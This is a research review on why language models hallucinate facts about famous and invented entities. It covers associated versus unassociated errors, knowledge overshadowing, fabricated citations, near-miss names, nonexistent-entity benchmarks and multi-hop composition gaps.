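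Post-training may explain why the models differ. Researchers could test this by tracing the circuit in one model just before and just after its developers train it to decline questions it can't answer. If the training creates the default, the recognition features should already exist before it, but the "can't answer" features should respond to assistant conversations in general only after it.

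## Fabricated details about famous people, works and organizations

A model may recognize a name strongly enough to answer a question about it but still be unable to retrieve the relevant fact. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. A model that relied on familiarity to judge whether it knew the answer would accept such errors.

### Wrong attributes, invented achievements and invented works

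Models sometimes give a real person a wrong attribute. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the open model OLMo was asked for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. Models also sometimes invent a person's achievements. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un, the leader of North Korea, as a famous singer there.

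A model may also invent a whole work. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found that GPT-4 listed a nonexistent book, "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". They asked it three times who wrote the book, and each time it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. When a model invents an article, it often also makes a false claim about an organization, the journal that supposedly published it.

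A search can show that a book doesn't exist. The false answer about Kim Jong Un is harder to detect from the model's internals, because he is real, training text mentions him often, and only the link between him and singing is false.

### Sorting wrong answers by where they come from

Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers by how much the model had relied on the subject's name to produce them. They turned Wikidata facts about people into 12,293 prompts to complete, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They used facts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, because these have a single answer that a model can't easily guess from the name. They tested the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, always taking the most likely next token.

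They then ran the prompts again, but blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. The model had to complete the sentence without what it had gathered about the person. To measure how much this changed its predictions, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here P and Q are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after blocking, and M is the average of the two. KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all tokens, of P × log₂(P/M). The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before blocking. The divergence is 0.53 if blocking swaps these probabilities and about 0.01 if it changes them to 0.8 and 0.2.

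The researchers set the threshold at the average divergence across all correct answers. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations, meaning that the answers came from a strong learned link to the subject, and called the rest unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

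By this standard, naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace should count as an associated error, because blocking attention from his name should change the output considerably. Guessing Portland for the unknown Brenda Johnston should count as unassociated, because the model may make that guess whether or not it can use her name. Both examples are illustrations, since the test had no questions about cities. Errors like the Obama one are easy to make. Cheang and colleagues give Chicago as the correct answer to where Obama studied, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago.

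### How associated errors resemble correct answers

Next, the researchers disrupted one part of the process at a time by corrupting the hidden states at the name, blocking attention from the name in a few layers, or corrupting the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The same parts mattered in the same layers for correct answers and associated errors, but all of them mattered much less for unassociated errors.

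A probe can learn to recognize unassociated errors because their hidden states form a cluster, whereas those of associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. At layer 25, the hidden states at the end of the prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 within the unassociated errors, compared with about 0.2 each within the correct answers and the associated errors. Unassociated errors cluster because little information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, so the hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the question, which many prompts share.

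Cheang and colleagues tested several detectors on the two kinds of error separately. For each kind, they trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B. The last row comes from a separate test, in which the model answered each question five times.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
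| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

In Mistral, the best detector reached 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

Page views didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers, so the subjects in the two groups must have been about equally popular. The best probe still did better than chance. This is some evidence against the strong version of the familiarity reading, which predicts an AUROC of 0.5 among equally familiar subjects. But equal popularity doesn't guarantee equal familiarity, and the probe may have learned something about the questions. For instance, if LLaMA was better at naming fathers than at giving birthdays, a probe would beat chance by recognizing only the type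 of question.

The difference also appeared after training. In one experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The training evidently did not help it distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training it on associated errors instead worked little better, since it then declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

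### Popularity changes the kind of error

Cheang and colleagues also divided the subjects into three groups by monthly page views. LLaMA's answers about the least and most popular subjects break down as follows:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors, which look like knowledge in the model's internal states, made up about 1% of errors about the least popular subjects (1 / (1 + 94)) and 29% of errors about the most popular (14 / (14 + 34)).

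Suppose a detector caught every unassociated error and nothing else. For the most popular subjects, it would remove 34 of every 100 answers, and 14 of the remaining 66 would still be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 48% to 21%. A judge that relied only on fame would do worse, because it would also let through the unassociated errors, which were the majority even among mistakes about famous people.

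### Whether the labels build in the result

The labeling method may guarantee the result. Cheang and colleagues define associated errors as the ones that change most when they block attention from the name, so these errors depend on that attention by definition. The choice of threshold adds to the problem because every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, while many correct answers depend on it less than that average.

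Cheang and colleagues accept this point about attention. They reply that they did not use the other two interventions to assign the labels, and that corrupting the hidden states at the name or at the end of the prompt also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. This helps, but the evidence is not fully independent, because corrupting the hidden states at a name changes the answer largely by changing the information attention carries from it.

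The detection results are a better reply. The labels ensure that a detector will fail if it measures only how much the model relied on the name, but the hidden states could still contain a separate sign of whether the answer is true. Probes trained on 2,000 examples found at most a weak sign, though a larger probe or more data might reveal more.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found a similar pattern without using attention to label the errors. It grouped questions by how strongly the entities in the question and the answer were associated, measured by how often they occurred together. When the association was stronger, models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often over ten attempts, even when they were wrong. Every detection method also became less accurate, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations. These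 results cover stated confidence, which Cheang and colleagues did not test.

The conclusion became more cautious between versions of the paper. The first version, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (October 2025), concluded that internal states encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness. In the July 2026 version, Cheang and colleagues write that internal states *mainly* reflect recall. An AUROC of 0.69 fits the later wording better.

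### When a common association displaces a rarer fact

A model can make an associated error even when the correct fact was in its training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call knowledge overshadowing. When two statements share most of their wording but one is much more common, the model gives the common answer to both. In OLMo's training data, they counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The model seems to have responded to "AI scientists" and largely ignored "female".

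To test this under controlled conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained models on made-up facts, such as where an event took place, and varied how many examples of the common kind there were for each rare one. They measured

relative hallucination rate = share of rare questions given the common answer / share of common questions answered correctly

If a model answers 90% of the common questions correctly and gives the common answer to 45% of the rare ones, the rate is 45/90, or 50%. For questions about location, Llama-2-7B's rate was 51% when common examples outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, and 74% at 100 to 1. The training data included the rare facts in every case. Larger models usually had higher rates, possibly because they generalize more strongly from the common pattern.

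The 2025 work describes the relation with a formula:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

R is the relative hallucination rate, P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, going from 5:1 to 10:1 adds as much to the rate as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The rate also rose as the two statements shared a larger proportion of the prompt's wording, since a few distinguishing words in a long prompt are easily missed.

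Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the displaced facts without further training. Their method hides parts of the prompt to find words whose influence the model has suppressed, then boosts the answers that depend on those words. This improved accuracy by 13% to 28% on three tests, so the models must have retained some of the facts they failed to give.

Ruscio and Thompson, who looked for readable answers inside failed attempts, describe how the competition plays out at the last layer. Each candidate's first token gets a score made up of a baseline, which is partly due to how common the token is, and support specific to the question. The correct answer wins only if this margin is positive:

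margin = (correct baseline − rival baseline) + (correct support − rival support)

Suppose the correct answer has a baseline of 2 and support of 6, while a common rival has a baseline of 5 and support of 4. The correct answer trails by 3 on baseline and leads by 2 on support, so its margin is −1 and the model picks the rival, even though the question itself favors the correct answer. Frequency is only part of the explanation, because removing its effect from the hidden state changed some of the model's choices but rarely led it to the correct answer.

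Under the familiarity reading, overshadowing means that if new text about a famous person keeps repeating the same fact, the name may become more familiar while facts mentioned less often become harder for the model to retrieve.

### Whether a model can tell that it has invented a reference

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models could recognize titles that the models themselves had invented. The researchers asked each model for five references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model, and searched the web for the exact titles. GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles. The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. They asked directly whether the work existed, and scored the share of "yes" replies in ten attempts. They also asked indirectly, by requesting the authors' names in three separate conversations, and scored how well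 the lists agreed.

Both methods worked well for GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.89 for the best direct question and 0.88 for the indirect one. They worked poorly for the smallest Llama 2 model. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense know when it is inventing a reference, and that changing how it generates text might therefore prevent some inventions.

Both the result and the failures are consistent with the familiarity reading. An invented title was probably never in the training data, so a model could score high just by recognizing real titles. The direct questions could miss invented titles that sounded plausible, such as a survey of a topic that has none. The indirect question could miss invented titles close to a famous one. For the invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of three replies named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory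 Data Analysis*. The indirect question could also make a real title look invented when a model recognized the title but couldn't recall who wrote it.

Invented references may be detectable without access to the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models and trained a classifier to detect invented ones from their text alone. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88, and 0.83 on references from models it had not seen in training. The most useful clue was that invented references list fewer authors. The data and models differ from those of Agrawal and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a model's judgment of its own references is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a check of their text.

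Agreement between models predicted accuracy even better. Before filtering, 16.5% of the references were accurate, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models produced. Models trained on similar text are likely to agree on works that appear in it often, so this filter probably favors famous works.

### How much of a real reference a model remembers

A reference can also be partly right. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were for papers that don't exist. Niimi had instructed the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure.

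The more often a paper had been cited, the more closely the model reproduced its details (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count, among papers that existed). References to papers with more than about 1,200 citations were nearly word-perfect. On Niimi's scale from 0 to 2, frequently cited papers averaged 1.25 and rarely cited papers averaged 0.73. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because invented papers have no citations and score 0, so they lower the rarely cited group's average. If all 17 invented papers were in that group, its real papers averaged about 1.09.

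The model learned titles and first authors from relatively few citations, but needed many more to learn journals and page numbers, and it hardly learned publication years at all. For a moderately well-known paper, it may therefore recognize the title and first author but make up the rest. Judging the whole reference by how familiar the title is would miss these errors.

### Invented references in published papers

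Many fabricated references now appear in the scientific literature. Nature (2026) reported that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation of an article he had supposedly published in *Nature*. No such article exists, but the title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. He suspected that an AI system had invented the reference.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections against scholarly databases. Some references fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as typing errors, so the researchers compared the rate of unmatched references with the rate before language models were widely used. They estimated an excess of 146,932 unmatched references for 2025. By August of that year, the excess was 0.27% of references in the biomedical collection PubMed Central and 1.91%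 in the social science collection SSRN.

An audit of PubMed Central published in *The Lancet* also found a steep rise, but its figures are much lower. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the audit, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% corresponds to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since the papers in their sample had about 51 references each. The figures probably differ largely because Topaz's team tried to separate fabrications from slips and formatting problems, while Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the earlier level.

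The two audits also give different impressions of who is named in invented references. Topaz said that the names are those of real, well-known researchers. In one cancer paper from 2025, 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated, and all named real experts in the field. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in invented references on the preprint server arXiv were 22% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. But those who did match had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references.

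A model that has learned to link a topic with its best-known researchers could produce this pattern by attributing an invented title to someone whose name fits. But writers may also be less likely to check a reference with a famous name on it, so more of those fabrications could reach publication. The real references in the same papers were also disproportionately by prominent authors, so the preference for famous names doesn't seem specific to fabrication.

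## Invented and altered names that look familiar

A fabricated reference is usually partly true because it names a real researcher. But when the subject of a question doesn't exist, the model has no facts about it to retrieve, so a confident answer is usually a fabrication. A judge that relied on familiarity could still conclude that the model knows the answer if the name looked familiar enough.

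### Three kinds of invented subject

A wholly invented name, such as Dornwick Plateau, combines common parts but refers to nothing. If a model judges by familiarity, it should usually decline to answer questions about the name, because the name as a whole is unfamiliar. A model that judges by whether it can retrieve the answer should also decline, so a correct refusal is weak evidence for either view. Only a confident answer would suggest that the parts had made the name seem familiar.

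A near miss is a famous name with a letter or a word changed, such as "Michael Joordan". If recognition depends on overall resemblance, the model should claim to know the altered name almost as often as the real one.

Every part of the name is familiar when the invented thing belongs to a known series, such as a film called *Toy Story 9* or a phone that its maker never released. If familiarity drives the model's judgment, it should answer confidently here too. But a model might also reason that the film came out after its training ended and probably has the same main characters, so a confident answer could come from inference.

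Slightly altered names provide the clearest test because each one has a real counterpart. Researchers can ask a model the same question about both names, and a consistent difference in its judgments must come from the altered letter or word. The test is only useful if the model knows the original name. *NAMESAKES* (2026), which studied image generators, found that real and altered names were much easier to tell apart when the real name was famous.

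A model that rejects slightly altered names may still be judging by familiarity, because it may recognize only the exact names. Ferrando and colleagues give two examples that suggest this, in which Gemma 2's unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

### How current models respond to near misses

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested three commercial models on near misses, which are names that differ from a real name by one edit. They chose 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed and invented up to four control names for each: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, an unrelated name that fitted the person's region and gender, and a near miss.

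The researchers showed the models each name on its own and asked whether they knew a specific real person with exactly that name. A model that did not, but knew of someone with a very similar name, was supposed to give that person's name in a separate field. The table shows the results in percent.

| Name shown | What the figure counts | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
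| Public figure | Claims to know the person | 92.7 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Same first name | Claims to know the person | 4.0 | 18.5 | 13.8 |
| Same surname | Claims to know the person | 3.3 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Unrelated name | Claims to know the person | 5.1 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
| Near miss | Links the name to the public figure | 66.0 | 95.3 | 79.2 |

The last row appears to measure something different from the others. The prompt told models to name a similar person only if they did not know the exact name. A model that did so had detected both the resemblance and the difference, so the 66% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not mean that it confused two-thirds of the near misses with the famous person. If the models followed the instructions, Claude claimed to know at most 34% of the near misses, GPT-5.6 Luna at most 21% and Gemini at most 5%. Those percentages also include any near misses that a model did not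 connect with anyone.

The figures for the other controls may overstate false recognition too. Wang and Song excluded a control name only if it belonged to someone with at least ten pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites, so some of the names probably belong to lesser-known people whom the models do know. All three models claimed to know the controls that shared a first name or surname with a celebrity slightly less often than the unrelated names, so the shared name did not make them seem more familiar.

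The experiment also measured whether the models used what they knew about the famous person. The models read short texts about someone with one of these names and had to label the person's occupation, age and country using only the text. Some texts, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", gave no relevant information. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the famous person's occupation for 17% of the real names. It did something similar for near misses about 1% of the time, and never for the other controls. Claude and Gemini never did so for any name.

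Changing one letter of a famous name removed almost all of GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to fill in remembered labels. If the model had treated the altered name as the famous one, whether by mistake or by correcting the spelling, it should have filled in these labels about as often for both. A familiar-looking name was therefore not enough to produce the effect, at least in a task that told the model to rely on the text.

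Names that only resembled famous ones still had a small effect in another task. Models rated job applicants' leadership on a ten-point scale from notes that mentioned only hobbies. Giving the applicant a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, while a name similar to a famous one raised it by 0.06.

### Correcting a misspelling or mistaking one name for another

Treating a name that closely resembles a familiar one as a misspelling is often sensible. Suppose 10,000 users mean to ask about a famous person and 1% of them make the same typo, while two other users ask about an obscure person whose name really has that spelling. Of the 102 questions with that spelling, 100 are about the famous person, so answering about that person would be a good reading of the user's intent, even if the model detected the wrong spelling.

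*TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a hallucination detector instructed to treat a name that is wrong by very few letters, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren", as a likely typing error and give it a low hallucination score. This rule is reasonable for judging ordinary answers, but it would hide the errors that a near-miss test is meant to find.

The reply can indicate whether the model corrected the altered name or mistook it for the famous one. If the model says it doesn't know the altered name and asks whether the user meant the famous one, it has corrected the spelling openly. If it answers about the famous person and spells the name correctly, it has probably corrected the spelling silently. If it describes the famous person but repeats the altered spelling, it may have mistaken the name, or it may have recognized the error and copied the user's wording.

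A follow-up can show whether the model silently corrected the name or falsely recognized it. Researchers could tell the model that the spelling is correct and that the question is about a different person. The model should then abstain if it had corrected the name, but might repeat the same biography if it had falsely recognized it. Because models often change their answers when a user objects, researchers would also need to challenge some correctly spelled names in the same way and check that the model keeps those answers.

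Researchers could also vary how plausible the error is. Someone might type "Joordan" by accident, but would be unlikely to type "Turquoise" instead of "Yellow". If a model gave facts about the Beatles song as confidently when asked about "Turquoise Submarine" as when asked about a title with a doubled letter, then correcting a typo would be a poor explanation for its answers.

### Benchmarks of things that don't exist

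Several benchmarks test models on other kinds of invented subjects. Their results depend heavily on how the designers made the names and which questions they asked.

*HalluLens* created invented names in two ways. For species and medicines, it swapped words between real names, producing animals such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checked the results against the databases the real names came from. For businesses, events and products, it had language models invent names, then searched the web to make sure nothing matched. It then asked models to describe each subject and counted a reply as a false acceptance if it treated the subject as real.

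All 13 models, most of them from 2024, accepted the recombined names more often than the ones that language models had invented. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the invented ones. The figures were 11% and 2% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and 95% and 78% for a small Mistral model. The familiarity reading predicts this difference if real parts make a name seem familiar. But the two sets covered different subjects, and models may be more willing to describe an unknown beetle than an unknown bookstore. A species can also exist without being in the database, so models may have been right to accept some of the names.

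Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, recombined real names on a larger scale, producing over 60,000 invented terms and entities. For example, they blended parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it. To invent events and organizations, they joined a phrase that recurs in many real names to a rarer word or phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". These names resemble invented members of a series, because the recurring phrase shows what kind of thing the name should refer to. Jung and Gonen kept only names with no exact match in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

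In this study, models accepted an invented subject more readily when the question assumed that it existed. Six small open models treated invented subjects as real in 16% of replies when asked whether the subject existed, but in 33% when asked what the name meant. For invented terms, the figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were 3% and 35%. For invented entities, however, Gemini's rate was about 29% on both questions.

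The name is the same in both questions, so its familiarity alone can't explain the difference for terms. Either the model can detect that a term is unknown but doesn't use this information when a question assumes the term exists, or the direct question makes it more likely to answer "no". To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the model also answers "no" when asked directly whether real but obscure terms exist.

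Models treated invented subjects much like rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented subjects correlated at 0.76 with those for rare subjects and at 0.32 with those for common subjects. Judging by familiarity would produce this pattern, since a name the model has barely encountered looks much like one it has never encountered. Judging by whether an answer can be retrieved might too, because the model can recall little about either kind of subject.

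The results also depend on the scoring rule. Jung and Gonen counted any answer about an invented subject as a hallucination unless the model abstained, and they counted suggesting that the user had made a typing error as abstention. One of their invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could explain the phrase sensibly from its parts and still be counted as hallucinating. Of 64 abstaining replies that the researchers examined, 11 still contained false claims about related subjects.

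Models do particularly badly when an invented term is a minor detail in a longer question. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* describes an experiment with 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a blood test for "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots hallucinated in 50% to 82% of cases. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced these errors. The warning added no information about the invented terms, so the models must have been able to treat at least some of them with more suspicion.

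### Where models do well, and what counts as nonexistent

Models do much better when researchers ask directly whether they know a name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know at most about 5% of Wang and Song's controls, excluding near misses, and the models Li and Shi tested almost always reported recognizing neither of two invented entities.

A single model's results can vary widely with the test. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B could tell real entities from fictional and made-up ones. It misjudged only five of 156 candidates, including four of the 51 made-up names. In *HalluLens*, which asked for descriptions, the same model accepted 15% of the names that language models had invented and 67% of the recombined ones.

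A chatbot with web search can also detect that a search finds nothing. Jung and Gonen observed that this often helped commercial chatbots abstain, but abstaining for this reason is weak evidence about whether a model can judge its own knowledge.

Something that doesn't exist can still be familiar. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates newly invented names from names of fictional things, which probably appeared in a model's training data. The distinction is easy to miss. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) gives "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology" as an example of an invented expert, but Eleanor Vance is also the main character of Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*.

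An invented name can also become familiar after people write about it. Researchers published information about a fake skin condition, bixonimania. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots later suggested it to users with sore, itchy eyes. The chatbots may have learned of the condition in training or found it through a web search. Either way, they had access to text about it, so this error differs from inventing facts about an unknown name.

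### How the form of a name can make it seem familiar

A model can also get information from part of a name without having stored anything about the whole name. Drug names are a good test because their endings follow an official system. For example, names ending in "-cillin" belong to antibiotics related to penicillin.

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built sets of three drug names, such as the real "ampicillin", the invented "dimicillin", which has the same ending, and the invented "dimiglimto", which keeps no part of the real name. Web searches found no drugs with the invented names. Ten models chose among definitions, with "non-existent drug" as one option, and answered questions about whether the drug worked for a particular condition. The models treated names like "dimicillin" as real drugs more often than names like "dimiglimto", and they tended to accept even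 "tablecillin", which begins with an everyday word.

The researchers also measured how much a model relied on the ending of a real drug's name. Leaving aside an average over ten invented variants, the score is

ending score = (P(real ending only) − P(neither part real)) / (P(real name) − P(neither part real))

where P is the probability the model gives to the correct definition. If this is 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for "dimicillin" and 0.1 for "dimiglimto", the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three-quarters of the model's apparent knowledge.

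One small Qwen model relied mainly on the name's ending for 206 of 653 real drugs, and on the full name for 157. For another 250, it did not reliably do better with the real name than with a nonsense one. A small OLMo model, whose training data is public, relied more on the ending for drugs that appeared less often in that data, though the correlation was weak (−0.21).

A model can reasonably infer that the invented name "dimicillin" would refer to an antibiotic, but it errs if it treats dimicillin as a known drug and supplies details. Mo and colleagues examined 70 replies that made this error and found that 79% included facts about real drugs, often because the model mistook the invented name for a synonym of an existing product. Models can also confuse real drugs that have similar names. For example, OLMo described antazoline partly with facts about naphazoline.

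To find where the ending has its effect, the researchers copied hidden states from a prompt with a name like "dimicillin" into one with a name like "dimiglimto". Copying the state at the name's last token in layers 2 to 10 made the model much more likely to choose the antibiotic definition. Models also gather information about a real entity at the last token of its name in early layers, so a familiar ending may trigger part of the process that normally follows recognition.

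The form of a name carries information outside medicine too. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that models tended to classify people's names as places when the names resembled place names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.0 Flash classified people with surnames missing from a US census list as accurately as it did others, so it can't have relied only on familiarity with common surnames.

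The way a model splits a name into tokens could have a similar effect. An invented name made of ordinary words, such as the nonexistent bookstore Storyhouse, may consist of one or two common tokens, each with many associations from other text. A random string of letters usually splits into more tokens, and rarer ones. A misspelled name could also be easier to detect than one in which an ordinary word has been swapped for another, because a misspelling can break a common token into unusual fragments, while the swap leaves only common tokens.

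Tokenization does not seem to explain this for drug names. In three models, Mo and colleagues found no significant link between the ending score and either the number of tokens or how closely the token boundaries matched the drug's ending. They did not test the names of people or works, which have no official system of endings for a model to rely on.

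## Questions that combine familiar things

Real names, like invented ones, can mislead a model that relies on familiarity to judge whether it knows an answer. If a question combines several famous names, the model may recognize all of them but be unable to work out the answer, or there may be no answer. The familiar names still suggest that the model knows the answer, so these questions are a strong test of whether its judgment relies on familiarity.

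### Chains, intersections and false premises

Answering a chained question requires using one fact to find another. To answer "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?", a model has to identify Steven Spielberg as the director and then recall that he was born in Cincinnati. Researchers call each fact a hop, and they call Spielberg the bridge entity because he links the two facts without being named in the question. Judging how familiar the bridge entity is requires the model to identify it first. If a famous film had an obscure director, a judgment based only on the names in the question would be misleading.

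An intersection question asks for something that two names share, such as the film in which Leonardo DiCaprio and Tom Hanks both appear (*Catch Me If You Can*). The model can start from either actor, so it has two chances to recall the film. If each actor's name leads to the film 70% of the time, independently, both fail only 9% of the time. The model must then check that the other actor is in the film too. Otherwise, it may name a famous film that has only one of them in it.

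A question can also assume a nonexistent link between two real things. "In which film did Alfred Hitchcock direct Tom Hanks?" has no answer, because Hitchcock's last film came out in 1976 and Hanks's first in 1980. A model might abstain by replying "I don't know", or use knowledge about both men to reply "there is no such film". Researchers need to score these replies separately, because only the second shows that the model detected the false premise.

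### A worked example of a chain

Suppose a model knows each link in a chain with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It knows both links of a two-link chain with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it can complete the chain at most 81% of the time, leaving aside lucky guesses and memorized answers. If it also sometimes fails to join links that it knows,

P(completes the chain) = pⁿ × jⁿ⁻¹

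where n is the number of links, p is the probability of knowing each one, and j is the probability of joining one link to the next. The table uses p = 0.9 and compares perfect joining with j = 0.6. The judge considers only the familiarity of the parts, so it always gives a score of 0.9.

| Links | Completes the chain, j = 1 | Completes the chain, j = 0.6 | Judge's score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
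| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 |

The links may not be independent. Famous films tend to have famous directors, so a model that knows the first link is probably more likely to know the second. If the model always knew both links or neither, the limit for two links would be 90% instead of 81%. Failures to join the links would still lower that figure.

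A judge could correct its average score by subtracting a fixed amount for each extra link, which requires no knowledge of the model. Lower confidence on longer chains is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. A better test would compare chains of equal length whose links the model can all answer separately, and check whether its confidence is higher on the chains it completes.

### The compositionality gap

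Ofir Press and colleagues gave this failure its name in 2022. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, they tested GPT-3 models on two-link questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and found that the models often failed on a chain even when they could answer both of its parts. The compositionality gap is

gap = chains answered wrongly although every link was answered correctly / all chains whose links were all answered correctly

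If a model can answer both links of 200 chains but answers the full question for only 120 of them, the gap is 80/200, or 40%. The measure excludes chains with a link the model can't answer, so it isolates the failure to combine facts.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found the gap in newer models, using tasks such as going from a book to its author's birth year. The gap, averaged over four tasks, two of which concerned words or arithmetic instead of named things, fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. In a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the share of questions for which the model knew every link did not correlate across tasks with the share for which it also completed the chain. How well that model answered the parts of a task would therefore not have helped to predict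 how well it could combine them.

### Silent recall in two steps

A model that completes a chain without writing out the intermediate step may have identified the bridge entity internally, or it may have found a shortcut. If a song's title, its singer and the singer's mother often appear in the same articles, the model could learn to link the title directly to the mother and recall the answer as a single fact.

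Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the internal steps in three LLaMA-2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they read a score for the first token of Wonder's name from the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", then compared it with the score after changing the description in one of two ways. Replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller" removes both the link to Wonder and a title that often appears near his name. Replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist" keeps the title, so it better controls for names that simply occur together.

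In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original description gave Wonder's name a higher score than a description with a different title in up to 71% of comparisons, and a higher score than one with a different relation in up to 63%. Chance would be 50%. Part of the 71% may have come from the title alone, since the figure was lower when only the relation changed. To test the second step, the researchers adjusted the hidden state to strengthen the recall of Wonder and checked whether the prediction moved closer to the answer the model gives when the prompt names him directly. It did about 60% of the time. Both steps worked together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, and in more than 80% for some types of question. The first step became more reliable in larger models, but the second did not.

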